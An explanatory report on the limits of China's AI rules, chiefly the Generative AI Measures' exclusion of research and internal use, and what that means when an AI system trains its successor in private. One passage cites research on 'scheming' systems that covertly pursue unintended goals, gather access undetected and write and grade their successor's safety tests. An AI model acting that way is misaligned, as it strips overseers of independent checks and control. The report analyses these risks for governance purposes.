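# Scope limits of China's AI regulations for internal and state research

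## How China makes AI rules, and what it means for an AI to train its successor

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules, most of which cover a particular kind of online service, such as recommendation feeds, AI-altered video or chatbots. The main rule for chatbots and similar systems is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures), in force since 15 August 2023. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes research and use that stay inside an organisation. This exclusion matters more than it did in 2023 because AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones, and they can do so before releasing a product to the public. Whether Chinese law covers this work depends on which official documents bind a company and what the work involves.

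### The ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese authorities publish laws, regulations, measures, provisions, standards and frameworks on AI, and the names are a poor guide to their force. The upper ranks follow from the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), the statute on how the country makes statutes. For standards and guidance, a useful account is Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide from mid-2026. Strongest first, the ranks are these:

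| Rank | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The National People's Congress (the legislature) and its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council (the cabinet) | Binding; must accord with the Constitution and statutes |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | Ministries and other central agencies with rule-making power | Binding |
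| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The Standardisation Administration | Binding in the area it specifies |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The Standardisation Administration | Not enforceable, though regulators consult it when they judge compliance |
| Guidance, such as a safety framework | Various bodies | Not binding |

The Generative AI Measures and the other rules on algorithms from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, are in the third rank, which limits what they can do. Under Article 11 of the Legislation Law, only a statute can define a crime and its punishment, and under Article 12 the legislature cannot delegate that power to the State Council. The CAC therefore could not use its own measures to make it a crime to let one AI system train another.

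An exclusion in a departmental rule does not exempt anyone from higher-ranking laws. A laboratory outside the scope of the Generative AI Measures still has to obey the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law wherever its work involves networks, important data or personal information.

Bodies other than ministries can also write departmental rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the bill that revised the Legislation Law, lists the ministries and commissions, the central bank, the audit office, agencies directly under the State Council with regulatory authority, and any other body that a statute empowers. Its example of the last kind is the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party entity that is only nominally a state body.

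China's mandatory standards are binding, like its rules. GB 45438-2025, for example, specifies how providers must label AI-generated content. The industry ministry has since proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that would define the responsibilities of developers as well as manufacturers and operators, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. It is still only a proposal for public comment, but it suggests that officials see mandatory standards as a way to govern developers' conduct, in addition to products' technical details.

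### The missing AI statute

None of China's statutes in force deals only with AI. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article that directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision. According to Legal 500, the article contains no detailed duties for companies.

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work towards a general Artificial Intelligence Law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). It listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation for the sound development of AI, as the law professor Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs.

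In its plans for 2026, the State Council undertook to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But the NPC Standing Committee's annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), does not include AI among its 15 bills for continued review or its 19 for first review. It lists AI among the preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft, with review to follow if circumstances allow.

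In the latest official statement, on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), said that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean broadcaster's report on the same briefing, describes broad guidelines covering AI from development to use. A "whole life cycle" would presumably include training. But neither account contains a draft or a timetable, and Wang's wording leaves open whether the rules for developers would be a statute, a mandatory standard or something weaker.

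A statute could also take time, because the Standing Committee generally votes on a bill only after deliberating on it at three meetings, although one is enough in an emergency. Departmental rules avoid that procedure, which helps explain why Chinese regulators have preferred what Legal 500 calls a "small-incision" approach of writing a narrow rule for each technology or use as it appears.

### The regulators, and why they began with online content

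The CAC has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules. It also runs the two main checks on AI services: algorithm filing, in which a provider registers details of its algorithm, and the security assessment, which covers safety and content. Both apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, publishes the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC guidance. The framework first appeared in 2024 and reached version 3.0 in September 2026.

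Two ministries are more closely involved in research. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees policy on AI research and innovation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, helps write standards, and co-issued the rules on ethics review of AI projects. Both therefore have an interest in the field's progress and some power over its direction.

The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces and makes their regulations under a separate procedure. Its chairman, Xi Jinping, signed an order revising that procedure, as Xinhua reported in *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military legislation* (2024).

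The CAC's background explains much about the shape of the rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment study, identified information control as a central goal of all three early measures, which covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Its sequel, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), found that the recommendation rules started with Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm picked stories for each reader and so weakened the Party's control over which stories people saw. The synthetic media rules started with face-swap videos that caught the public's attention and made officials think about deepfakes.

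Content was not the regulators' only concern. A 2020 magazine article about delivery workers, whose routes and deadlines were set by an algorithm, caused an outcry, and within a year regulators had written protections for such workers into the draft rules. Both kinds of harm reach people through a running service, not through a model that only its developers can use, so a regulator that starts from these harms will naturally write rules for services.

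Sheehan expected in 2023 that the CAC's leading role might weaken as regulation moved beyond content, and that the science ministry might gain influence if attention turned to the underlying research. That has not clearly happened. In mid-2026, Legal 500 still describes the CAC as the principal regulator. The nationwide enforcement campaign the CAC launched that April dealt mostly with matters close to its earlier work: missing filings, weak security review, unlabelled AI content and false information. The campaign also targeted poor governance of training data, the item most closely related to how developers build a model.

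### What it means for an AI to train its successor

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model performs well on its training material. A developer makes a new version in roughly five steps, often returning to earlier ones. Suppose a company has a working model, A, and wants a better one, B.

Engineers first gather text, code and other data, discard poor material, and often have an existing model write or grade more. If A takes over this step, it chooses what B learns from, and its mistakes can pass into B through material that no person has read.

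Researchers then run experiments. Because a full training run is expensive, they test changes on small models and carry over what works. People limit the pace, since somebody has to think of each experiment and read the result. When A designs the experiments, the pace depends more on the supply of computing power, and the human researchers may see only a summary written by A.

The training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, with crashes to repair and settings to adjust. An AI system in charge of it needs permission to run code, use the chips and handle B's weights, which is much more access than any customer's chatbot has.

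Next the company tests B's skill and whether it behaves safely. If A writes and marks these tests, the company loses its independent check on both models, which is a more serious change than a gain in speed. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treat this as one route to loss of control. They worry about a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system did AI research or replaced safety researchers, it could gather access and resources undetected.

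The last step is to decide whether to scale B up, discard it, or use it to replace A. As long as a person makes that decision, the process has one point where it cannot continue without human approval, but once A makes it, the process continues unless someone intervenes.

Many developers already hand parts of this work to AI. Stix and colleagues cite the use of AI to write training software and to generate and curate training data, and a 2024 report that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code. Autonomous successor training here means an AI system designing, running and judging the training of its next version with little or no human direction. None of the cited uses meets that definition, and neither does a team whose model writes most of the code while people pick the experiments and approve each run. The boundary is a matter of degree, so a company could cross it gradually,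 without a clear moment of change.

Recursive self-improvement is repeated successor training in which each version is better than the last at producing the next. For example, A trains B, B trains C, and C comes sooner or improves more because B is a better researcher than A. A single round does not establish it. If B writes better prose than A but is no better at running experiments, the improvement does not compound.

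### Before anyone outside sees a model

All five steps can take place in internal use, meaning that an organisation runs an AI system itself without offering it to outside users. There is no technical obstacle to this, because the developer already controls the data, chips and weights, and B can be trained and tested without customers. Some of the training data may come from conversations with the public, but those conversations are with A.

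Companies also have commercial reasons to keep AI systems internal. Stix and colleagues argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before selling them, because these systems can replace the labour of AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable labour a company has. A firm that is ahead may also prefer not to show competitors what it has, and some systems might never be released. This is a forecast that relies on statements by the heads of American and British laboratories, and Stix and colleagues concede that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally. Chinese developers have much the same incentive to automate research, but the study is not evidence of what they do.

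Under Chinese law, a provider that has to file its algorithm does so before launch, along with a security assessment where one applies. This timing is awkward because B already exists by then. It may have worked inside the company for months and may already have begun to train C.

Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, so some of those laws might apply to internal use without amendment. They did not extend that review to China, where the Generative AI Measures apply to services offered to the public. It therefore remains unclear which Chinese rule, if any, applies while an AI system inside a company or institute chooses the data, designs the experiments, runs the training, judges the result and decides whether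 to continue.

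## What the algorithm and generative AI rules cover and leave out

Three CAC rules might apply to a laboratory that trains AI systems: the Algorithm Provisions on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), the Deep Synthesis Provisions on AI-generated or AI-altered media (January 2023) and the Generative AI Measures. All three apply to services. Only the Generative AI Measures expressly exclude research and internal use. The CAC's first draft of those measures, released in April 2023, did not contain this exclusion.

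### The two earlier rules

Article 2 of the Algorithm Provisions covers the use of "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The term includes algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches or dispatch workers, as long as they are used to provide information to users. A chatbot can therefore fall under the Provisions, but a model that only its developers use probably does not, because nobody is using it to provide an internet service.

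Some of the duties concern engineering. Article 7 requires providers to set up systems for reviewing how their algorithms work and for technology ethics review, and Article 8 requires regular checks on models, data and results. Such checks could uncover a fault in how a company built its model. But these duties apply to the company as a service provider, so they do not cover a model that has never been part of a service.

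The Deep Synthesis Provisions have a similar scope clause. They cover technology that generates text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, including question-and-answer dialogue, according to the English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. They reach further up the supply chain by extending several duties to "technical supporters", the organisations that supply technology to a service. A supporter must keep training data secure (Article 14), review its algorithms periodically (Article 15) and file them (Article 19). It must also arrange a security assessment if it supplies tools for generating faces or voices, or for generating scenes that might affect national security.

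A company that only builds models and never deals with the public can therefore have duties because of a customer's app. The January 2022 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), included technical support in the scope clause. The final Article 2 omits it, although later articles still give technical supporters duties. In both versions, the technology must support a service, so a laboratory that keeps its model to itself does not count as a technical supporter.

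Neither rule limits its scope to services for "the public", so it is somewhat unclear whether either covers tools that a company runs for its own staff. The China Project's July 2023 commentary *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* called the scope of the Deep Synthesis Provisions ambiguous and said the Generative AI Measures made the limit clear.

### From the April draft to the July text

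The CAC issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a discussion paper from a Japanese economic research institute, suggests that the CAC began work on the Measures because the Provisions could not deal with systems like ChatGPT. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. A CAC meeting approved the Measures on 23 May, six other agencies consented, and the final text came out in July.

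| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products and serving the mainland public | Using generative AI technology to serve the mainland public |
| Research and internal use | No exclusion | Outside the Measures if there is no service to the mainland public |
| Quality of training data | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
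| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public | For services able to shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. The law firm Han Kun's marked-up comparison of the draft and final texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the word for "research and develop" was deleted from Article 2 and "products" was replaced by "technology". Translators have read the original sentence in two ways, and the effect of the deletion depends on which reading is used.

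In *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) rendered the draft's scope as two separate activities, the research, development and use of generative AI products and the provision of services to the public. On this reading, the draft covered a laboratory with no users. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the accounting firm PwC treated the same sentence of the draft as a single condition that applied to anyone who developed and used such products to provide services to the public. On PwC's reading, a laboratory that served nobody was already outside the draft, and the later exclusion only made this explicit.

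PwC's reading fits the Chinese better, because a single grammatical particle closes the whole clause and makes it one condition. It also fits the rest of the draft, which placed most duties, including those on training data, on "providers", defined in Article 5 as those who use generative AI products to offer services such as chat or image generation. Even if the draft covered a laboratory without users, it imposed few duties on one. Still, a company reading the draft in April 2023 could not be sure that its internal projects fell outside the rules, and it did not have that assurance in writing until July.

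### Why the drafters narrowed the scope

*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, an official question-and-answer document on the Measures available from the Fushun government, repeats the exclusion without giving a reason for it. It describes the general aims of the Measures as promoting the technology while dealing with false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security and bias. It also cites an instruction from Xi Jinping to value the development of general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risks.

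Lawyers and commentators gave more specific reasons for the exclusion. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from Han Kun, attributed it to public comments on the draft. They thought it would reduce companies' compliance work while they developed models, and ease their worries about using generative AI to make their own staff more efficient. The China Project stressed the second benefit. It expected organisations to use generative AI widely in-house, and thought that regulating this use like a public service would only slow adoption.

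The drafting group had also changed. The CAC had released the draft alone, but the final text carried the names of seven agencies, including the state planning agency and the science ministry. It also added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to its legal basis. The China Project read the prominence of the planning agency and the science ministry as a sign of greater emphasis on innovation. Kawashima contrasts a draft shaped by the CAC's role in managing public opinion with a final text that turned sharply towards innovation. The timing also fits this shift. Jia and Wang (2023) point out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the Measures appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the big technology firms.

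PwC offered another explanation, which it presented as a guess. Because the exclusion lists particular kinds of institution, the drafters might have wanted to leave room for separate rules for each. The economic explanation has more support, because several other changes in the final text also helped developers. But it too is mostly inferred from the text and its timing, and Duan and colleagues do not identify the comments that led to the change.

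### How Article 2 works

Article 2 of the final Measures has three paragraphs. The first applies the Measures to the use of generative AI technology to provide content-generating services to the public in mainland China. The second gives precedence to any separate state rules on using such services for news, publishing, film or artistic creation. The third contains the research exclusion.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, exclude the research, development and use of generative AI by industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and related professional bodies, provided that they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The list of organizations ends with "etc.". The exclusion sets no limit on a model's size or abilities, the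 computing power behind it or how much of the work an AI system does, so it applies equally to a student project and a company's most powerful unreleased model.

The list includes neither the armed forces nor government organs, but a ministry or military laboratory with a purely internal model is still outside the Measures because it does not serve the public. PwC observed that the first paragraph already leaves out any service not offered to the public, whoever provides it, and therefore found the wording of the exclusion imprecise. Article 2 does not expressly exempt a government body that opens a chatbot to the public.

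The exclusion is harder to apply to companies that both serve the public and do internal research. Suppose a firm runs a public chatbot and also trains an experimental model that no customer can use. If the exclusion depends on the activity, the experimental model stays outside the Measures. But if it depends on the organisation, the firm loses the exclusion for all its work, because it has provided a generative AI service to the public. The first paragraph favours exclusion by activity, because it applies the Measures to a use of the technology, not a type of company. The official question-and-answer also supports this reading, since it describes generative AI services as what is being governed. However, the exclusion itself refers to organisations that have not served the public, so the other reading is possible.

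### The duties on a public service

Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programmable interface (API). An API lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The definition can therefore cover a developer that offers its model only through an API.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing from providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". None of the three rules defines this phrase. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), another Han Kun commentary, interprets it using a 2018 regulation on security assessment, which lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and similar services. In 解 and 赵's experience, regulators read the phrase broadly, and a service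 may qualify if it is open to an indefinite range of users or lets people post and comment.

To file, a company first submits information about itself through the CAC's online system, then information about the algorithm and the product. It must state who is responsible for algorithm security and attach its own assessment of the algorithm's risks. The regulator has 30 working days to decide once the materials are complete. In 2023, 解 and 赵 found that requests for corrections usually stretched this to two or three months.

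Under Article 24 of the Algorithm Provisions, to which the Generative AI Measures refer, a provider must file within ten working days after starting the service. The April 2023 draft of the Measures would have required filing beforehand. In practice, many providers cannot wait until after launch, because Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires app stores to check filings and security assessments and act against apps that break the rules. At the end of July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, telling their developers that they lacked the required permits.

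The security assessment is a separate process. Under the 2018 regulation, a provider assesses itself and is responsible for the result. It must do this when a service with these properties goes online, when new technology or a marked rise in users greatly changes the service's influence, when the spread of illegal content shows that existing safeguards are inadequate, or when the authorities ask in writing. The assessment covers staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and content review. In 2023 the police and the industry ministry ran their own security assessments, and it was unclear whether the authorities would combine them. TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024) later set out basic security requirements, again for generative AI services.

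### How far back the duties reach

Several of the Measures' duties concern training, which happens before a company has a service. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and take effective measures to improve the quality of their data. Article 8 requires them to write clear rules for labelling training data, check the quality of the labels and train the labellers. Article 4 requires them to take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, select data and build models.

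These duties would have little effect if they covered only what a company did after launch, because the model has already learned from its data by then. Removing the influence of an unlawful source may require a new training run. Article 19 lets regulators ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how it labelled them and how its algorithm works. A laboratory that intends to release a model therefore has good reason to follow Article 7 from the first day of training, although the Measures do not yet apply to it. This reason is absent when a laboratory never intends to release its model.

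Article 7 may apply sooner to a company that already runs a public chatbot. It requires "providers" to carry out pre-training lawfully, and does not expressly limit this to the model behind the public service. Read literally, it could cover every model the company trains, including those it keeps private. It is more natural to read it as covering only the model behind the public service, because Article 2 limits all the Measures to services for the public. On either reading, Article 7 is about data. It would not stop an AI system from choosing the data, running the experiments or deciding whether to train another version, as long as the data and any underlying model came from lawful sources.

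### Where the boundary is unclear

The Measures do not define "the public". The easiest case to classify is a company whose own employees use a model at work, since the exclusion expressly covers use by enterprises. But they set no headcount above which users become "the public", and contain no guidance on contractors, sister companies or a university's students.

It is less clear whether the Measures cover suppliers that sell only to businesses. The China Project read the final text as exempting AI applications for enterprise use, and PwC thought that the Measures now covered only those who serve the public directly. But 解 and 赵 thought that a supplier may well count as serving the public, even if it sells only to businesses, when a customer uses its model to serve an indefinite public, for example in a customer-service tool. Luo, Dan and Ponder (2023), lawyers at Covington & Burling, similarly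 thought in *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* that both the developer and the company using its model could be covered. The definition in Article 22 supports this broader view because it includes developers that sell access through an API, usually to other businesses. A model that a bank uses only for its own analysts would still fall outside the Measures.

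A limited preview does not automatically count as research. 解 and 赵 warned that a test version might already be a public service, especially once there were enough testers, but they could give no figure because the Measures contain none. Whatever the company calls its testers, ten outside specialists checking a model for faults look like part of its development, while fifty thousand people on a waiting list look like the public.

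The Measures do not mention open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer may be running no service at all. A company that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model is clearly a provider. The original developer might be one too if publication counts as providing a service by "other means" under the definition of a provider, but that would stretch the word "service" a long way. The developer might also be a technical supporter under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, though that rule seems to be written for suppliers who know which service they are supporting. Whether these rules cover the developer matters for successor training because an outsider who downloads the weights can use them to train a further model in private.

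The Generative AI Measures protect the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a service solely for users abroad. Under Article 20, the CAC can have a foreign service blocked if that service reaches mainland users and breaks the rules. The Algorithm Provisions apply to the use of the technology within mainland China to provide internet information services, and do not specify where the users must be. On a literal reading, they could therefore cover a Chinese company that serves only users abroad from computers in Hangzhou, even if the Generative AI Measures do not.

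### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The CAC's later rules on AI content have stayed close to this pattern. In March 2025, it and three other agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated material. Article 1 of the translated *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) lists the Algorithm Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions among the rules' legal bases. This suggests that the labelling rules also focus on services, although a list of legal bases does not itself determine a rule's scope. Whatever their scope, a duty to label content would do little to control how one model trains another.

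The rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, are clearer evidence, because an AI system that runs experiments for engineers falls well outside both the draft and final versions. The CAC's draft of December 2025 applied to products and services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public in mainland China. 贾 and 龙 (2026) noted in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft made no distinction between Chinese and foreign providers, so it could also cover services offered from abroad. The final version, in force since 15 July 2026, is narrower. It covers only services that provide continuous emotional interaction and leaves out everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation.

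### An example: model B from training to release

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a model, A, which only its staff use. From January to March, A selects training data, designs experiments and runs the training of a new model, B. The laboratory keeps B private from April to November and releases it as a public chatbot on 1 December. The laboratory has no other public service.

| Period | What happens | Duties under the three rules |
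|---|---|---|
| January to March | A trains B | None |
| April to November | Only staff use B, and B begins to design its successor, C | None |
| From 1 December | The public can use B | Security assessment, algorithm filing, and the duties on training data, content and users |

During the first three months, the laboratory does not have to tell the CAC that the project exists or that an AI system is running it. Higher-ranking laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, still apply, and the project may also need an ethics review under separate rules.

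After B is finished, the research exclusion still allows staff to use it to write code, test other models and plan C. But if the laboratory lets outsiders try B in October, it may already be providing a service, depending on how many outsiders there are and how it selected them. The laboratory would have to ask the regulator to be certain.

The planned launch gives the laboratory reason to act before its legal duties change. An open chatbot would almost certainly count as able to shape opinion. If filing takes two or three months, the laboratory has to submit its materials in September or early October to finish before 1 December. The CAC would then first hear of B five or six months after training ended. If the laboratory relied on the deadline in Article 24 instead, it could file in mid-December. The items listed in that article include the type of algorithm, the form of service and a self-assessment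 report, but not how much of the training an AI system carried out.

The laboratory becomes a provider on 1 December. Inspectors can then ask where B's training data came from, including the material that A wrote or selected in January. An unlawful source would be a problem even though the Measures did not apply when A chose it. The laboratory must also label generated images and video, protect users' information, handle complaints and deal with illegal content.

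If the laboratory had already offered A to the public, it would have been a provider in January, and the literal reading of Article 7 could have covered B's training data from the start. Replacing A with B in an existing chatbot might also require less paperwork than launching a new one. The laboratory would have to update its filing within ten working days if the filed information changed, but it would need a new security assessment only if the change met one of the conditions in the 2018 regulation.

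Meanwhile, the laboratory can keep using B internally to train C. If the CAC finds a serious breach in the chatbot, the strongest penalty in the Generative AI Measures themselves is an order to suspend the service. That would cut off public access to B but would not require the laboratory to stop using B to train C.

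## Four views of what the research exclusion means

Under the three CAC rules, a laboratory can use one model to train the next indefinitely, as long as it keeps the models private. There are four views of how much this matters. The gap view is that the exclusion leaves the riskiest stage of development without any filing, test or notice. The release view is that the rules start to apply at the right point, because harm comes through use and a model must pass checks before the public gets it. The state-reach view is that other rules and informal pressure bind Chinese laboratories regardless of Article 2. The state-programme view is that private laboratories are not the main issue, because state and military work would stay outside any civilian rule.

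Most people who hold these views were writing about other subjects, such as compliance costs or American law, rather than successor training in China. Some of the links between their arguments and the exclusion are therefore inferences.

### The gap view

The general case comes from studies of American and European companies. It begins with Stix and colleagues' claim that developers use their most capable systems internally before selling them. The guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives a recent example. The American company Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that unreleased models are the first to develop abilities that could help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons.

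*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the problem to three assumptions that AI rules inherited from product regulation: that development and deployment happen at different times, that risk comes from external use, and that duties should begin when a product reaches the market. It adds that public release produces signals outsiders can observe, while internal use does not. The study covers the European Union and the United States, but its description also closely fits the Generative AI Measures. Successor training does not fit the assumptions, because model A is already at work while model B is still in development, and A could do damage without any outside users.

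Nobody seems to have made this case specifically against Article 2. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It says that China requires assessments before deployment, but that measures to reduce catastrophic risk "throughout the R&D process" remain underdeveloped. It proposes that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. It also mentions a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, under which crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development as well as release. So some Chinese institutions already accept that a limit might have to apply before a model is public.

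However, Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy would close only part of the gap. It would make the policy and the dangerous-capability tests conditions for registering a generative AI model, so it would not cover a laboratory that never launches a service and therefore never registers. A company with a public chatbot would need a policy that sets thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, and that policy could include safeguards for the next model while it was still in training.

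### The release view

Lawyers welcomed the exclusion in July 2023. Duan and colleagues praised the approach as cautious and tolerant. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) called the exclusion a "pro-innovation carve-out". Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (2025) presents the change as part of an official effort to balance development and security. It also reports the legal scholar Wang Liming's argument that China's greatest danger is falling behind.

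Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* helps explain why excluding research would suit the government. Generative AI threatens the Party's control over information, but Beijing also fears missing out on the technology's economic and military benefits. A rule that covers only public services deals with the threat and leaves researchers free to pursue the benefits.

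The argument for the line has three parts. A model on a company's own machines cannot mislead or defraud the public. Researchers try many things that fail, so having to file each experiment would be a heavy burden, and the regulator would learn little from the filings. The public is still protected, because a chatbot has to pass checks before its public release.

These checks have become more demanding since 2023. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes two registration tracks that have developed in practice, one for algorithmic services, which emphasises their effects on behaviour and society, and one for large models, which emphasises technical capabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must document its training data and its plan for monitoring the service, and its model must pass tests for 31 security risks. Review at release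 can therefore cover how a model was trained. Sheehan's 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment likewise described the algorithm registry as holding information on how developers train their algorithms.

In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, applies the argument to much more powerful models. He writes that the Measures "regulate the service, not the model", and treats release as the decisive moment for control. If a Chinese company built a model as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, he expects regulators could extend the security assessment from content to capabilities. They would need new standards for what triggers a review, disclosure of cyber and autonomous abilities, and tighter checks after retraining, but no new legal theory.

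The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a committee of Chinese and foreign experts, takes a similar position on timing. It recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. How much this would protect anyone from successor training depends on what "deployment" means. If deployment begins with the first public user, B can work on C for months without being tested. If it includes using B inside the laboratory, the recommendation is close to what holders of the gap view want.

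The release view is weakest in assuming that use begins at release, because an AI system that runs experiments for its developer is already in use. The lawyers of 2023 were thinking about compliance work and office tools, so it would be unfair to say they defended unsupervised successor training. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's current requirements mainly address content and security harms and do less to prevent catastrophes. Better tests at release could fix this for models that a company intends to sell, but not for those it keeps in-house.

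The case for free research also leaves open which organisations it should cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which is about the United States, proposes regulating large AI developers as organisations, instead of the usual options of regulating AI models or their uses. A Chinese rule of this kind could leave universities and small firms alone while placing duties on the few companies able to train the most powerful models, whether or not they released them.

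### The state-reach view

The legal half of this view is that Article 2 limits only one of the many rules listed in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes having separate rules as an advantage because China can add targeted ones quickly and connect them to established cybersecurity and data institutions. On this reasoning, a gap in the text matters less in China than in a country that would need years to close it.

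The other half concerns power that officials exercise without a specific rule. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished writing the Measures. Hogue-Spears, who also holds the release view, points to two events in 2026. The state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up, and the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. He considers it settled that Beijing can control a powerful model, and asks only how little it would have to add to its existing rules to do so.

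Some people outside China also argue from the government's motives. According to Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), the AI scientist Max Tegmark said that China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, because the Party would lose control to it. Tegmark was relying on Elon Musk's account of telling Chinese officials this in 2023. Tangermann reported for the website Futurism that Musk said publicly that his warning "did resonate" with them. Both statements depend on Musk's account of his own conversations. Even if that account is accurate, a government that fears losing control still has to find out what a laboratory is doing before it can intervene.

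Beijing may also choose not to act. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* says it is entirely possible that the risk of cyberattacks will lead Beijing to tighten control of open models, but that this has not happened yet. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that laboratories can still decide whether to publish the weights of their best models. The strongest version of the state-reach view, that every Chinese laboratory is already under effective control at every stage, is a reconstruction. Hogue-Spears comes closest to stating it, but he accepts that the Measures exclude research and internal tools.

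### The state-programme view

No known writer holds this view outright, so it too is reconstructed from separate observations. The armed forces make their own rules, and civilian discussion of AI safety often treats military work separately. The World Internet Conference report calls military AI an important part of safety governance but leaves it out of its analysis. In September 2026, China's deputy representative at the United Nations urged governments to approach military AI cautiously, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, but his appeal does not bind any laboratory.

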